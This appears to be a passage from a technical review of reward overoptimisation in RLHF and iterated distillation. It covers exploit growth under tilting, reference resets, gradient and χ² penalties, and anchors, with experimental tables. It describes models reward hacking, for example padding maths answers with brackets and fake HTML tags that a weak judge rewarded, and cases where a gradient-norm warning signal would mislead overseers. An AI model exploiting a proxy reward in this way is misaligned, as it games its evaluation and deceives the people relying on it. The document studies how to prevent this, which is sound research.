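true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)] / ρ,

where ρ is the correlation. For a tilt of normally distributed scores with ρ = 0.9, the right side is positive only up to about 1.4 nats. The true reward may continue to rise after that, but the correlation no longer guarantees it. In their language-model experiment, the two rewards were positively correlated under the starting policy. Training without any penalty still reduced the true reward, played by a larger reward model, from 16.37 to 9.16. The bound is also their argument for penalising χ² instead of KL.

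### Why policy gradient neglects rare errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the overtaking formula. Under policy-gradient training, they find, errors on rare responses hardly matter. They study a softmax policy on a single prompt with exact gradients and very small steps. In the simplest version, where responses share no features, the logit of a response (the number that the softmax exponentiates) grows at the rate

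π(y) × [r̂(y) − E_π[r̂]].

The ordinary gradient described earlier is slow to raise the probability of rare responses because it scales each response's update by π(y). Exact tilting has no such factor, so the odds of a rare exploit relative to other responses grow as fast as those of a common exploit with the same reward.

If we solve the policy-gradient equation for the three-response example from the same starting probabilities, the good response reaches 95% after 19 units of training time, while the exploit's share shrinks from 0.01% to 0.007%. The exploit takes over only after about 1.5 million units. Under exact tilting, the good response peaks at about 84% before the exploit replaces it.

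Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on this process:

- Harmful errors include a top score for a bad response, which can lead to exploitation. A middling score for a common bad response can also slow training, because the policy lingers there.
- Benign errors include wrong scores that are still below the policy's starting average, unless the response is actually the best one. They also include errors on responses with very low starting probability.
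- Beneficial errors include low scores for common, mediocre responses, which would otherwise absorb probability before the best response could grow.

The first kind of benign error is also benign under exact tilting. The average proxy reward never falls, so a response that scores below the starting average loses probability in every round. The second kind is not benign under exact tilting, because enough rounds of tilting make a rare exploit common.

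Even policy gradient gives only limited protection against rare errors. Shang and colleagues prove that the erroneous and correct rewards produce nearly the same policy up to time T if the misjudged responses have a low enough initial probability, but that threshold shrinks exponentially with T. In a real network, responses also share features, so an exploit that resembles common, high-scoring responses can become more likely along with them. The factor of π(y) also slows the growth of rare excellent responses as much as that of rare exploits.

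Iterated distillation targets the exact tilt, which the overtaking formula describes. How closely a run follows that target depends on whether its batches contain the rare response.

The clearest example of a helpful reward error comes from an experiment by Shang and colleagues with exact gradients, where the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. With these correct rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled. When the mediocre response's reward was changed to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the stall can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough.

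Exact tilting has a shorter delay. Suppose the best response starts with probability 0.01% and the mediocre one with 10%. With correct rewards, the best response overtakes the mediocre one at a total tilt of 34.5. If the mediocre response is wrongly scored at −1, the best response outweighs all others combined at a total tilt of 4.6. This error helps only if the developer continues tilting long enough, because at a total tilt of 2 the average true reward is 0.45 with the correct scores and −0.81 with the wrong ones.

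The same mechanism affects partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints, giving it either half a point for each constraint it met or one point only if it met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while with the stricter reward it could learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

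### Scoring reward models by harm

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the highest score. This measure counts every misranking equally. Shang and colleagues tested two changes to it. The first ignores a misranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average, since those responses should become less likely anyway. The second weights each comparison by how likely the policy is to produce its responses, adjusted for length.

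They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, and used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Ignoring the apparently harmless misrankings when measuring accuracy usually gave a better prediction of which reward model would raise the true reward most. But the rank correlation between the accuracy measures and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

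Weighting accuracy by the probability of the responses didn't consistently improve its predictions, although in theory errors on improbable responses are harmless. Shang and colleagues infer that such errors are not the main reason why ordinary accuracy predicts so poorly. They suggest that rankings carry little information about the size of reward differences, and that test sets often lack the relevant prompts and responses. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, predicted the results much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

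For exact tilting, starting probabilities would be the wrong weights to use in a test, because a rare exploit that later dominates the policy would count for almost nothing.

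## Step size, sampling and imperfect distillation

In the exact recursion, only the product ηT matters, so the step size is a free choice. In practice, each round uses a limited batch of responses, and training stops before the model matches its target. The step size then determines how many samples a run needs and how much error it accumulates.

### The sampling cost of a tilt

Each round estimates the tilted policy by importance sampling, which draws samples from the current policy and gives high-scoring ones more weight. *Importance Sampling* (2015) proves that the error is proportional to √(ρ/K), where K is the number of samples and ρ is the coverage coefficient from the previous section, measured here between the tilted policy and the current one. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a tilt of strength λ gives ρ = exp(λ²σ²), so K must exceed exp(λ²σ²) for the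 estimate to be useful.

Now split the same tilt into T rounds with η = λ/T. Tilting a normal distribution leaves its variance unchanged, so every round needs about exp(λ²σ²/T²) samples, and the whole run needs about

T × exp(λ²σ²/T²).

For λσ = 4, a tilt that raises the average score by four standard deviations, the counts are:

| Rounds T | Step ησ | Samples per round | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
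| 1 | 4 | 8.9 million | 8.9 million |
| 2 | 2 | 55 | 109 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.7 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 10.3 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 40.4 |

These counts are thresholds rather than recommended batch sizes. Limiting the error to 10% per round takes 100 times as many samples, or about 1,000 in total for eight rounds and 890 million for one. The total threshold is smallest at T = √2 λσ, where each step is about 0.71/σ and about 2.3λσ samples are needed. The number of samples then grows linearly in λ, instead of exponentially in λ² as it does with a single round. The count leaves out the compute used to train the model in each round, and accounting for it would favour somewhat fewer and larger steps.

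Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove a milder threshold in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. In fairly general settings, about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient, where KL is the divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. For λσ = 4, this is exp(8), or about 3,000 samples, in one round, compared with about nine in total over eight rounds. The two thresholds differ because a few very large weights can greatly increase the mean squared error while the typical error stays moderate. Above the milder threshold, the error bound in *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) falls only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

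*Beyond exponential tilting* also notes that KL averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens the effect of rare, large ones. In reward tilting, those weights often belong to exploits. In the three-response example, the target at a total tilt of 8 has a KL of 6.9 nats from the starting policy. A batch of exp(6.9), or about 990, responses has a 91% chance of containing no exploit, even though exploits make up 75% of the target.

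Developers usually have a fixed number of samples per prompt, often 8 or 16, which limits how large a step they can take. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests tempering, which means choosing a target closer to the sampling distribution, as a smaller η does. K weighted samples carry about as much information as K × exp(−η²σ²) unweighted ones, a figure called the effective sample size. Keeping it at least K/2 requires η ≤ 0.83/σ. With 16 samples and η = 2/σ, the formula gives 0.3, which means that a single response has most of the weight and the update is close to imitating best-of-16. The highest of 16 normally distributed scores is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so no choice of η can raise the average score by more than that in one round.

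### Small rounds bring rare exploits within reach

Drawing only K samples per prompt also limits how quickly a rare exploit can spread. The weights for each prompt sum to 1, so no sample can have a weight above 1. A response with probability p appears Kp times on average in K samples, so its average weight in the training target is at most Kp. One round can therefore multiply its probability by at most K on average, however large η is. With 16 samples per prompt, an exploit that starts at one in a million rises to at most 16 in a million after the first round and can't dominate before the fifth.

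Repeated best-of-16 on the three-response example gives these figures:

| Rounds | Equivalent single best-of-N | Good | Exploit | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 81.3% | 0.2% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 256 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 66.4% | 33.6% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.1% | 99.9% | −1.00 |

Selecting once from 16 samples reaches only the first row. Reaching the last row in a single selection would take 65,536 samples per prompt, while the loop needs 64. The calculation assumes that each round matches its target on average, which is unrealistic for a single prompt because most batches contain no exploit. But a network shares its parameters across prompts, so an exploit that earns a high score on one prompt can spread to others. With 1,000 prompts and 16 samples each, an exploit with a frequency of 0.01% appears 1.6 times per round on average, which may be enough for training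 to start amplifying it.

Sessa and colleagues give a further reason for small rounds in best-of-N distillation. The target raises a response's estimated rank to the power N − 1, which amplifies errors in the estimate. Suppose a response outscores 90% of the others but happens to beat 15 of the 16 samples it is compared with. This error inflates its weight by 4% when N = 2 and 13-fold when N = 64. Their practical algorithm uses N = 2 and only two comparison samples. A response that scores below both gets a reward of −log 16, and any other response gets 0. A response of median rank scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, exactly the logarithm of its rank of 1/2.

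### How errors add up over rounds

No round reaches its target exactly. Let ε_t(y) be the difference between the log-probability that the trained model gives to y and the one that the target gives. Each round then adds η r̂(y) + ε_t(y), minus a constant, to the log-probability. After T rounds,

log π_T(y) = log π_0(y) + λ r̂(y) + Σ ε_t(y) + constant.

If the errors are independent between rounds, with mean zero and standard deviation s, their sum has a standard deviation of s√T. If every round repeats the same bias b(y), the sum is T × b(y). Since T = λ/η, the policy is

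π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(λ [r̂(y) + b(y)/η]).

The bias acts as an unintended second reward. It can come from drawing training samples at a temperature below 1, which in every round favours responses that already have high probability under the model, or from capping response length. A bias of 0.05 per round in favour of some trait has the same effect as 0.05 points of proxy reward when η = 1, and 0.5 points when η = 0.1. The bias may not show up in the proxy reward at all.

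Small steps therefore have a cost of their own. Suppose λσ = 4, each round has 1,000 samples, the variance of the random error is exp(η²σ²)/1,000 per round, and the repeated bias is 0.02. The errors in the final log-probabilities are then roughly:

| Rounds T | Random error | Accumulated bias | Combined (root of summed squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
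| 8 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Running too few rounds requires large steps, which make the weights too uneven for the batch size, while running too many lets the bias from each round accumulate until it dominates. The best step size is therefore in between, and a developer should run fewer rounds when the bias per round is larger. Errors that shrink with the square of the step size add up to a total proportional to λη, so smaller steps always reduce them.

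Noise in the scores matters less than noise in the training. If an AI judge scores the same response a little differently each time, the noise is multiplied by η in the exponent, just as the reward is. After T rounds, the policy depends on the average score, so if the noise is independent and has a standard deviation of 1 in each round, its standard deviation in the average is 0.2 after 25 rounds. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) proves that estimation errors in reinforcement learning similarly average out under a KL penalty instead of accumulating, although some of the paper's assumptions fail for neural networks.

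Averaging helps only if the errors differ from round to round. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) stresses that errors cancel only under specific conditions, and that early errors are typically larger than later ones. It proposes a stronger KL penalty, and hence a smaller step, in rounds with large errors. *StaQ* (2025) raises the concern that successive errors are correlated, because each network starts from the previous one and much of the training data overlaps. In its tests on simple control tasks, however, the weighted average of recent errors fell below the latest single error as training went on. Iterated distillation has the same source of correlation, because each model starts as a copy of the last. A fixed reward model also repeats its scoring errors, so those never average out.

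### Forward and reverse KL in an unfinished round

A round that stops early leaves the student (the model in training) somewhere between the old policy and the target. Where it ends up depends on the divergence that training minimises. As described earlier, imitation minimises the forward divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), and reinforcement learning minimises the reverse one, KL(student ‖ teacher). As noted earlier, a small reverse-KL step can lower the average reward even when the teacher is better than the student. In the counterexample that Agrawal and colleagues construct, a forward-KL step would raise it. The last two columns show how fast each quantity initially changes in idealised natural-gradient training:

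| Response | Reward | Student | Teacher | Reverse-KL change | Forward-KL change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | +0.128 | +0.250 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | −0.643 | −0.400 |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | +0.515 | +0.150 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.194 | +0.050 |

Under reverse KL, most of the probability the mediocre response loses goes to the bad one, because the excellent one has only 5%. The forward-KL step moves the student in a straight line toward the teacher, so the average reward rises at a rate equal to the teacher's lead, 0.05. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any teacher better than the student, provided that the network can represent the required change and the distribution of partial responses stays fixed.

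As shown earlier, a small step toward an exactly reward-tilted teacher never lowers the average proxy reward, so the counterexample doesn't apply to such a teacher. An exactly tilted teacher's log-ratio to the student increases with reward. The teacher in the table can't be an exact tilt, because its log-ratio is 1.79 for the excellent response, −2.20 for the mediocre one and 0.26 for the bad one.

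When the teacher is tilted, reverse-KL training can give a higher true reward than forward-KL training. If each response has its own adjustable parameter, reverse-KL training interpolates between log-probabilities, so a student stopped halfway has received a smaller tilt. Forward-KL training interpolates between probabilities. In the three-response example, if a single overambitious round aims at a total tilt of 8 and training stops halfway, the reverse-KL student is at a total tilt of 4, with a proxy reward of 0.91 and a true reward of 0.78. The forward-KL student is an even mixture of the starting policy and the target. Its proxy reward is almost the same, 0.92, but 37% of its responses are exploits and its true reward is −0.20. With small steps, the two kinds of training agree to first order, so the choice matters much less.

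Experiments don't settle which divergence is better. Sessa and colleagues distilled best-of-8 into a summarisation model with each divergence and with an equal mixture of the two. The mixture came close to the target on both measures, while pure imitation produced lower-ranked outputs. Agrawal and colleagues compared their forward-KL method with SDPO, which uses the reverse divergence, in four areas of science. After five hours of training Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 76.1% with their method and 73.0% with SDPO. But the teacher was the model itself with extra feedback in its prompt, rather than a reward-tilted model, and the methods differed in how they assign credit to early tokens.

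The second difference can lower the reward on its own. SDPO adjusts each token to reduce the current mismatch with the teacher, and ignores how that token affects mismatches later in the response. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which ignoring later mismatches leaves the first choice unchanged and earns a reward of 1/3, while the full gradient earns 2/5. When they removed the term for later mismatches from their own method, it did worse on materials science questions. Imitating complete, weighted responses avoids this problem because each response's weight applies to all of its tokens.

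### Why reference resets beat a weaker penalty

In the exact theory, i rounds with a KL penalty of strength b have the same optimum as one round with b/i, yet in the experiment described earlier, Ackermann and colleagues got a higher true reward from resets than from the matching weaker penalty. Their full comparison covers four summarisation models. The 8-billion-parameter reward model that plays the true reward labelled the comparisons used to train the proxy, and it also judged how often each model's summary beat a reference summary:

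| Training method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B by 15.9 points, enough to overtake the larger Pythia model. The gain is smaller when results without resets are better, and Qwen 1.5B showed no gain. Resets made little difference to Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

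A weaker penalty doesn't reproduce the effect of resets. Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of fixed strengths on Pythia 1B, and none matched resets at any distance from the starting model. They also kept the original reference and reduced the penalty to b/i in period i, which gives every period the same theoretical optimum as resetting. This schedule beat a constant penalty but still fell short of resets. They think resets do better because they keep the policy near the good region found in the previous period, which a weaker penalty toward the original model does not do.

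Their main explanation concerns the shape of the proxy reward. A sharp maximum is one where small changes to the model, or to its responses, cause a large drop in score. If the true reward varies smoothly, two similar responses should have similar quality, so a large difference between their scores is probably an error. Suppose the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most d, and call a pair sharp if its responses are similar but their proxy scores differ by more than k, where k > d. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss, which measures how badly it predicts preferences, then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

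2 × [s(k) − s(d)]² × P(sharp pair),

where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and P is the probability that two of the policy's responses form such a pair. With k = 3 and d = 0.5, the factor before P is 0.22, so if a tenth of the pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

To test the idea, they tracked Pythia 1B through several resets. They measured sharpness by perturbing the model's weights at random 32 times and recording the largest fall in proxy reward. After each reset, the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and Bradley–Terry loss all fell, so training was still useful after the reward had stopped improving. Longer periods between resets also gave more true reward for the same KL divergence, but 400 steps took too much compute, and most runs used 200.

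Distillation error is another possible explanation, and these experiments don't rule it out. A round that trains for longer gets closer to its target, so it leaves less error for later rounds to build on.

### Penalising the gradient directly

If resets work by favouring flat maxima, a direct penalty on the gradient should work too. Ackermann and colleagues maximise the average proxy reward minus γ times the squared gradient norm. Computing the exact gradient of that penalty would take a lot of computation, so they approximate it. They compute the gradient, move the weights a small distance along it, compute the gradient again on the same responses, and use the difference. In one mathematics experiment, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

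They compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, using Qwen 2.5 models and stopping each run early. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they repeated the whole pipeline three times, including the training of the reward model. The win rates against reference responses were:

| Model | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
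| 1.5B, run 1 | 25.1% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 1.5B, run 2 | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 1.5B, run 3 | 38.5% | 42.4% | 40.2% |
| 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Resets beat an ordinary KL penalty in only two of the five comparisons, so the large gains on summaries don't carry over reliably. Resets may have helped less here because these runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps, which allowed only a few of them. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in every comparison, and lost to resets only in the run with the most accurate reward model. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preference labels and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well training recovered that model's preferences.

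The largest differences appeared with an AI judge that was easy to fool. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen 2.5 1.5B scoring the answers. Without a penalty, the accuracy of a policy the same size as the judge fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with a gradient penalty. In a run with a smaller policy and no penalty, the answers filled with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rewarded.

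### The gradient norm as a warning sign

In the runs with the AI judge, the gradient norm rose at about the time true accuracy began to fall. This could be a useful warning sign, because a developer can compute the gradient norm without knowing the true reward.

However, the gradient norm can rise during either learning or exploitation, and a low value can mean that nearly all responses are already exploits. In the runs with resets, the norm jumped at the start of every period, while the model was improving. In the three-response example, using a softmax policy with one parameter per response, the norm is 0.35 at a total tilt of 2, where good responses are replacing ordinary ones. It drops to 0.15 near the turning point, rises to 0.28 at a total tilt of 6 as exploits replace good responses, and falls to 0.009 at 12, when 99% of the responses are exploits.

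Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a gradient penalty could encourage exploitation if the reward model overrates a broad region of similar responses, because the maximum there is flat but wrong. The gradient norm would then mislead anyone monitoring it. They saw no such case in their experiments. Their proof also assumes that actions are continuous and normally distributed, and that the distance between them can be measured. But language models choose among discrete tokens, and the distance between two texts is hard to define. The smoothness assumption is weakest in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

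## Penalties that hold the model near its starting point

A gradient penalty may change which high-scoring responses a run finds, but it puts no limit on the total tilt. An anchor penalty does. With an anchor of strength β, each round maximises

Σ π(y) r̂(y) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t) − β KL(π ‖ π_0).

### Where an anchored loop ends

The maximiser mixes the log-probabilities of the two reference models and adds the reward:

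log π_{t+1}(y) = [log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_0(y) + η r̂(y)] / (1 + ηβ) + constant.

Suppose π_t is the starting policy with total tilt λ_t, so that log π_t(y) equals log π_0(y) + λ_t r̂(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives another tilt of π_0, with

λ_{t+1} = (λ_t + η) / (1 + ηβ).

Setting λ_{t+1} = λ_t gives λ = 1/β, and every round divides the remaining distance to that value by 1 + ηβ. Starting from zero,

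λ_T = (1/β) × [1 − (1 + ηβ)^(−T)].

The total tilt converges to 1/β, where β is the anchor strength, and the step size η affects only how quickly it converges. With β = 0.24, the total tilt comes within 1% of its limit after 195 rounds at η = 0.1, 22 rounds at η = 1 and four rounds at η = 10. Averaging the moving reference slows convergence further but doesn't change the limit.

In the three-response example, the true reward peaks at 0.777 when the total tilt is 4.14, which is where a run with an anchor of about 0.24 ends. A run with an anchor of 0.125 ends at a total tilt of 8, with a true reward of −0.498. With η = 1, that run is closest to the peak after its sixth round and then passes it. Doubling the anchor from 0.24 to 0.48 would lower the true reward much less than roughly halving it to 0.125 does, leaving it near 0.47.

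The limit is also the policy that a single round with b = β would produce. In the exact theory, a developer could therefore get the same policy without an anchor by stopping the loop at λ = 1/β, which agrees with what Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in experiments. An anchor also can't raise the peak of the true reward, because it moves the policy along the same path as the unanchored loop.

In practice, the anchor also keeps a repeated training bias from accumulating without limit, because each round shrinks the old errors as it adds new ones. A bias of b per round in the log-probabilities levels off at b × [1 + 1/(ηβ)]. With b = 0.02, η = 0.1 and β = 0.25, that limit is 0.82. Without the anchor, the accumulated bias would reach 8 after 400 rounds.

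This analysis assumes that the scale of the reward stays fixed, but many algorithms divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation under the current policy, σ_λ. As the policy concentrates, σ_λ can shrink, so a given difference in score has a larger effect. With this normalization, the loop stops only where λσ_λ = 1/β. In the three-response example, λσ_λ never exceeds about 3.63, so an anchor with β below 0.276 never stops the tilt, and stopping at the peak requires β = 0.59 instead of 0.24. Finite batches weaken this effect because a group of responses with identical scores carries no reward signal, so only the anchor affects the policy, pulling it back.

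### Anchors and moving references in image generation

In experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Zhu and colleagues combine an anchor with a moving reference. Their method, Centered Reward Distillation (CRD), draws 24 images per prompt and trains the model to make differences in log-probability, measured against the moving reference, match differences in reward. The unknown normaliser is the same for all images from one prompt, so comparing images only within a prompt cancels it. A separate averaged copy of the model generates the images, so the reference can lag behind without making the training samples stale.

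They trained on two rewards. One is the text-recognition score described at the start. The other, GenEval, uses automatic checks of whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. To look for exploitation, they scored images for a separate set of prompts with models of human preference that had played no part in training, including ImageReward. These are the results, with Flow-GRPO and AWM as two further methods for comparison:

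| Method | Text accuracy | ImageReward after text training | GenEval score | ImageReward after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| AWM, no guidance | 0.97 | −0.64 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| AWM, guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
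| CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The clearest evidence for the penalty is in the two Flow-GRPO rows, where it lowered the trained reward by at most 0.01 and raised ImageReward by 0.37 and 0.59. The problem is probably worse than the poor figures for DiffusionNFT and unguided AWM show, because Zhu and colleagues took those figures from early checkpoints, before the exploitation became severe.

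Some of CRD's advantage over DiffusionNFT may come from classifier-free guidance and not from staying close to π_0. Classifier-free guidance runs an image model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, which usually improves the picture. CRD's anchor is the guided version of the starting model, so staying close to it also trains the new model to imitate guidance. Guidance raised AWM's ImageReward score from −0.64 to 0.96. With guidance, AWM beat CRD on text accuracy and ImageReward, although Zhu and colleagues found its images oversaturated.

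The fast-moving reference that left only plain lettering raised the reward sooner, but also made the KL divergence from the starting model large and unstable. In the main text-rendering run, the reference took on 75% of the current model's weights at the first update, but only 0.1% per update after about 150 of the 720 training steps. From then on the reference was almost fixed, which by itself would have nearly stopped the tilt from accumulating. The GenEval run tests the anchor better because its reference was still taking on more than half of the current weights at the end, and ImageReward rose anyway.

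Zhu and colleagues also make the anchor's strength depend on the reward. They scale the raw reward to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply β by it, so the anchor is weaker for images that score lower. This sped up training with little loss of quality, and adding it to DiffusionNFT reduced the number of blank backgrounds. If we treat the strength as β times the average reward for a prompt, the tilt for that prompt ends at 1/(β × average reward), so the anchor is weakest on the prompts that are hardest for the model. Compared with a constant anchor, the tilt is only 9% higher for a prompt that ends with an average reward of 0.92, but more than three times as high for one that ends at 0.3.

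Keeping the model near its starting point doesn't always help. When the reward combined three models of human preference, DiffusionNFT reached an ImageReward score of 1.46, compared with 1.35 for CRD. ImageReward resembles the models used for training and may share some of their errors, but there was no sign of the collapse that followed training on text recognition.

### Replacing the starting model with an entropy bonus

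An anchor needs a copy of the starting model in memory, and some methods try to do without it. One substitute is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. In the loop, a bonus of strength κ gives

log π_{t+1}(y) = [log π_t(y) + η r̂(y)] / (1 + ηκ) + constant.

The total tilt now has a limit of 1/κ, as it does with an anchor. But each round also divides the contribution of log π_0(y) by 1 + ηκ, and nothing restores it, so in the limit the probability of a response depends only on its score. Fluent and meaningless strings with the same score become equally likely, and there are far more meaningless strings than fluent ones.

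Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested such a bonus on summarising Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, tried six bonus strengths, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. As a control, they ran the same pipeline with a KL penalty toward the starting model.

With the KL penalty, training was stable at all three model sizes at a learning rate of 10^−6. With the entropy bonus, the same rate led to overoptimisation at every size. Lowering it to 10^−7 made training stable for the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimised at every bonus strength, even at half that rate, and never improved on its starting point. In the stable runs of the smallest model, a bonus of zero worked about as well as any other, so the stability came from the low learning rate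 rather than the bonus.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how each term responds when the policy drifts. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from π_0 and pushes it back. An entropy bonus grows whenever the policy gives its own responses lower probability, regardless of where the policy has drifted. In their runs, the bonus declined while training was stable and rose as overoptimisation set in. The divergence between successive policies also kept growing, and limiting each update's change in probability to one part in 10,000 didn't stop this in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

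They then penalised entropy instead of rewarding it. This prevented overoptimisation in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, with results close to those of the KL penalty, but no setting worked for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They ran each configuration only once, so it is hard to say whether the middle size is the least stable. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's failure at all six bonus strengths is harder to attribute to chance.

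The same idea works better on fixed data. SimPO, which learns from stored comparisons without a reference model, corresponds to the entropy bonus as Direct Preference Optimization corresponds to the KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün found that it performed well on the smallest model at a low learning rate, though it overoptimised at a rate of 10^−6. A stored dataset limits which responses training can reinforce, unlike a loop that samples from its own latest model.

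### Penalties that react more strongly to rare responses

A KL penalty averages the logarithm of the density ratio ω(y) = π(y)/π_0(y) over the policy's responses. A χ² penalty averages ω(y) − 1 instead. In the three-response example at a total tilt of 8, the ratio is 2.5 for a good response and 7,484 for an exploit. The good response has a KL term of 0.9 and a χ² term of 1.5, while the exploit has a KL term of 8.9 and a χ² term of 7,483. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the KL term grows linearly in the log-ratio and the χ² term grows exponentially.

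Maximising Σ π(y) r̂(y) − β χ²(π ‖ π_0) gives a policy with

π(y)/π_0(y) = max(0, [r̂(y) − c] / (2β)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio now grows linearly with the score, so one extra point of reward can't multiply a response's odds hundreds of times unless β is tiny. In the three-response example, the χ² penalty gives:

| Strength β | Good | Exploit | True reward |
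|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.0% | 0.03% | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.996 |
| 0.005 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.98 |
| 0.0005 | 89.9% | 10.1% | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.00 |

The best KL anchor reaches only 0.777, and weakening it by 40% lets the exploit match the good response. The best χ² penalty still beats 0.777 when weakened a hundredfold. The example favors χ² because good responses start out fairly common. The χ² penalty would treat a rare but excellent response exactly like the exploit if both had the same score and starting probability.

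The χ² penalty must measure divergence from the fixed starting model. If it measures divergence from a moving reference instead, and each step is small, every round multiplies the probability of a response by about 1 + [r̂(y) − average]/(2β). Over many rounds, these factors compound into an ordinary exponential tilt.

Theory also favours χ², because 1 + χ² is the coverage coefficient in both the earlier bound on reward-model error and the lower bound from Huang, Block and colleagues' study of best-of-N. In experiments on language models, the advantage is small so far. Laidlaw and colleagues report a median true reward over five runs of 16.94 with a χ² penalty and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the starting model. They used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty. Across their experiments, χ² tended to work over a wider range of strengths, as the table above would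 suggest. Çağatan and Akgün say they could not reproduce the results of a related method that builds χ² into preference optimisation.

Any penalty based on density ratios is hard to estimate for rare responses. A common remedy, which Tang, Chen and He (2026) study in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, is to clip each sampled log-ratio to lie between −τ and τ. Clipping reduces noise, since their bound on sampling error is proportional to 1 + 2βτ, but it weakens the penalty where the log-ratio is largest. It also changes the objective, which introduces an error that more data does not remove.

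Clipping the log-ratios can make the penalty too weak to prevent exploitation. In the three-response example with β = 0.24, a policy that always gives the exploit has an objective value of 2 − 0.24 × 9.2 ≈ −0.21, far below the intended optimum's 0.49. If training clips log-ratios at 5, the exploit policy's value rises to 2 − 0.24 × 5 = 0.80, while the intended optimum's rises only to 0.51. The best policy under the clipped objective then exploits the reward model.

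### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive a χ² penalty by a different argument in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They assume only that the true reward has some correlation ρ with the proxy under π_0, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case value over all rewards with that correlation.

The worst case has a short derivation. Shift and scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π_0. Every candidate for the true reward is then ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times some function u that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward. The policy's average of u equals the covariance of u with the density ratio ω under π_0. The proxy accounts for g² of the variance of ω, which is χ² in total, so the most damaging u lowers that average by √(χ² − g²). The guaranteed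 gain in true reward is therefore

ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²).

The earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues starts from the same assumption. Squaring and rearranging shows that both bounds are positive exactly when g² > (1 − ρ²)χ², so they guarantee improvement over the starting policy in the same cases. When both are positive, the newer bound guarantees a larger gain. For a tilt of normally distributed scores with ρ = 0.9, the largest gain it guarantees is 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.48 for the older bound. Both bounds peak at just over half a nat from π_0.
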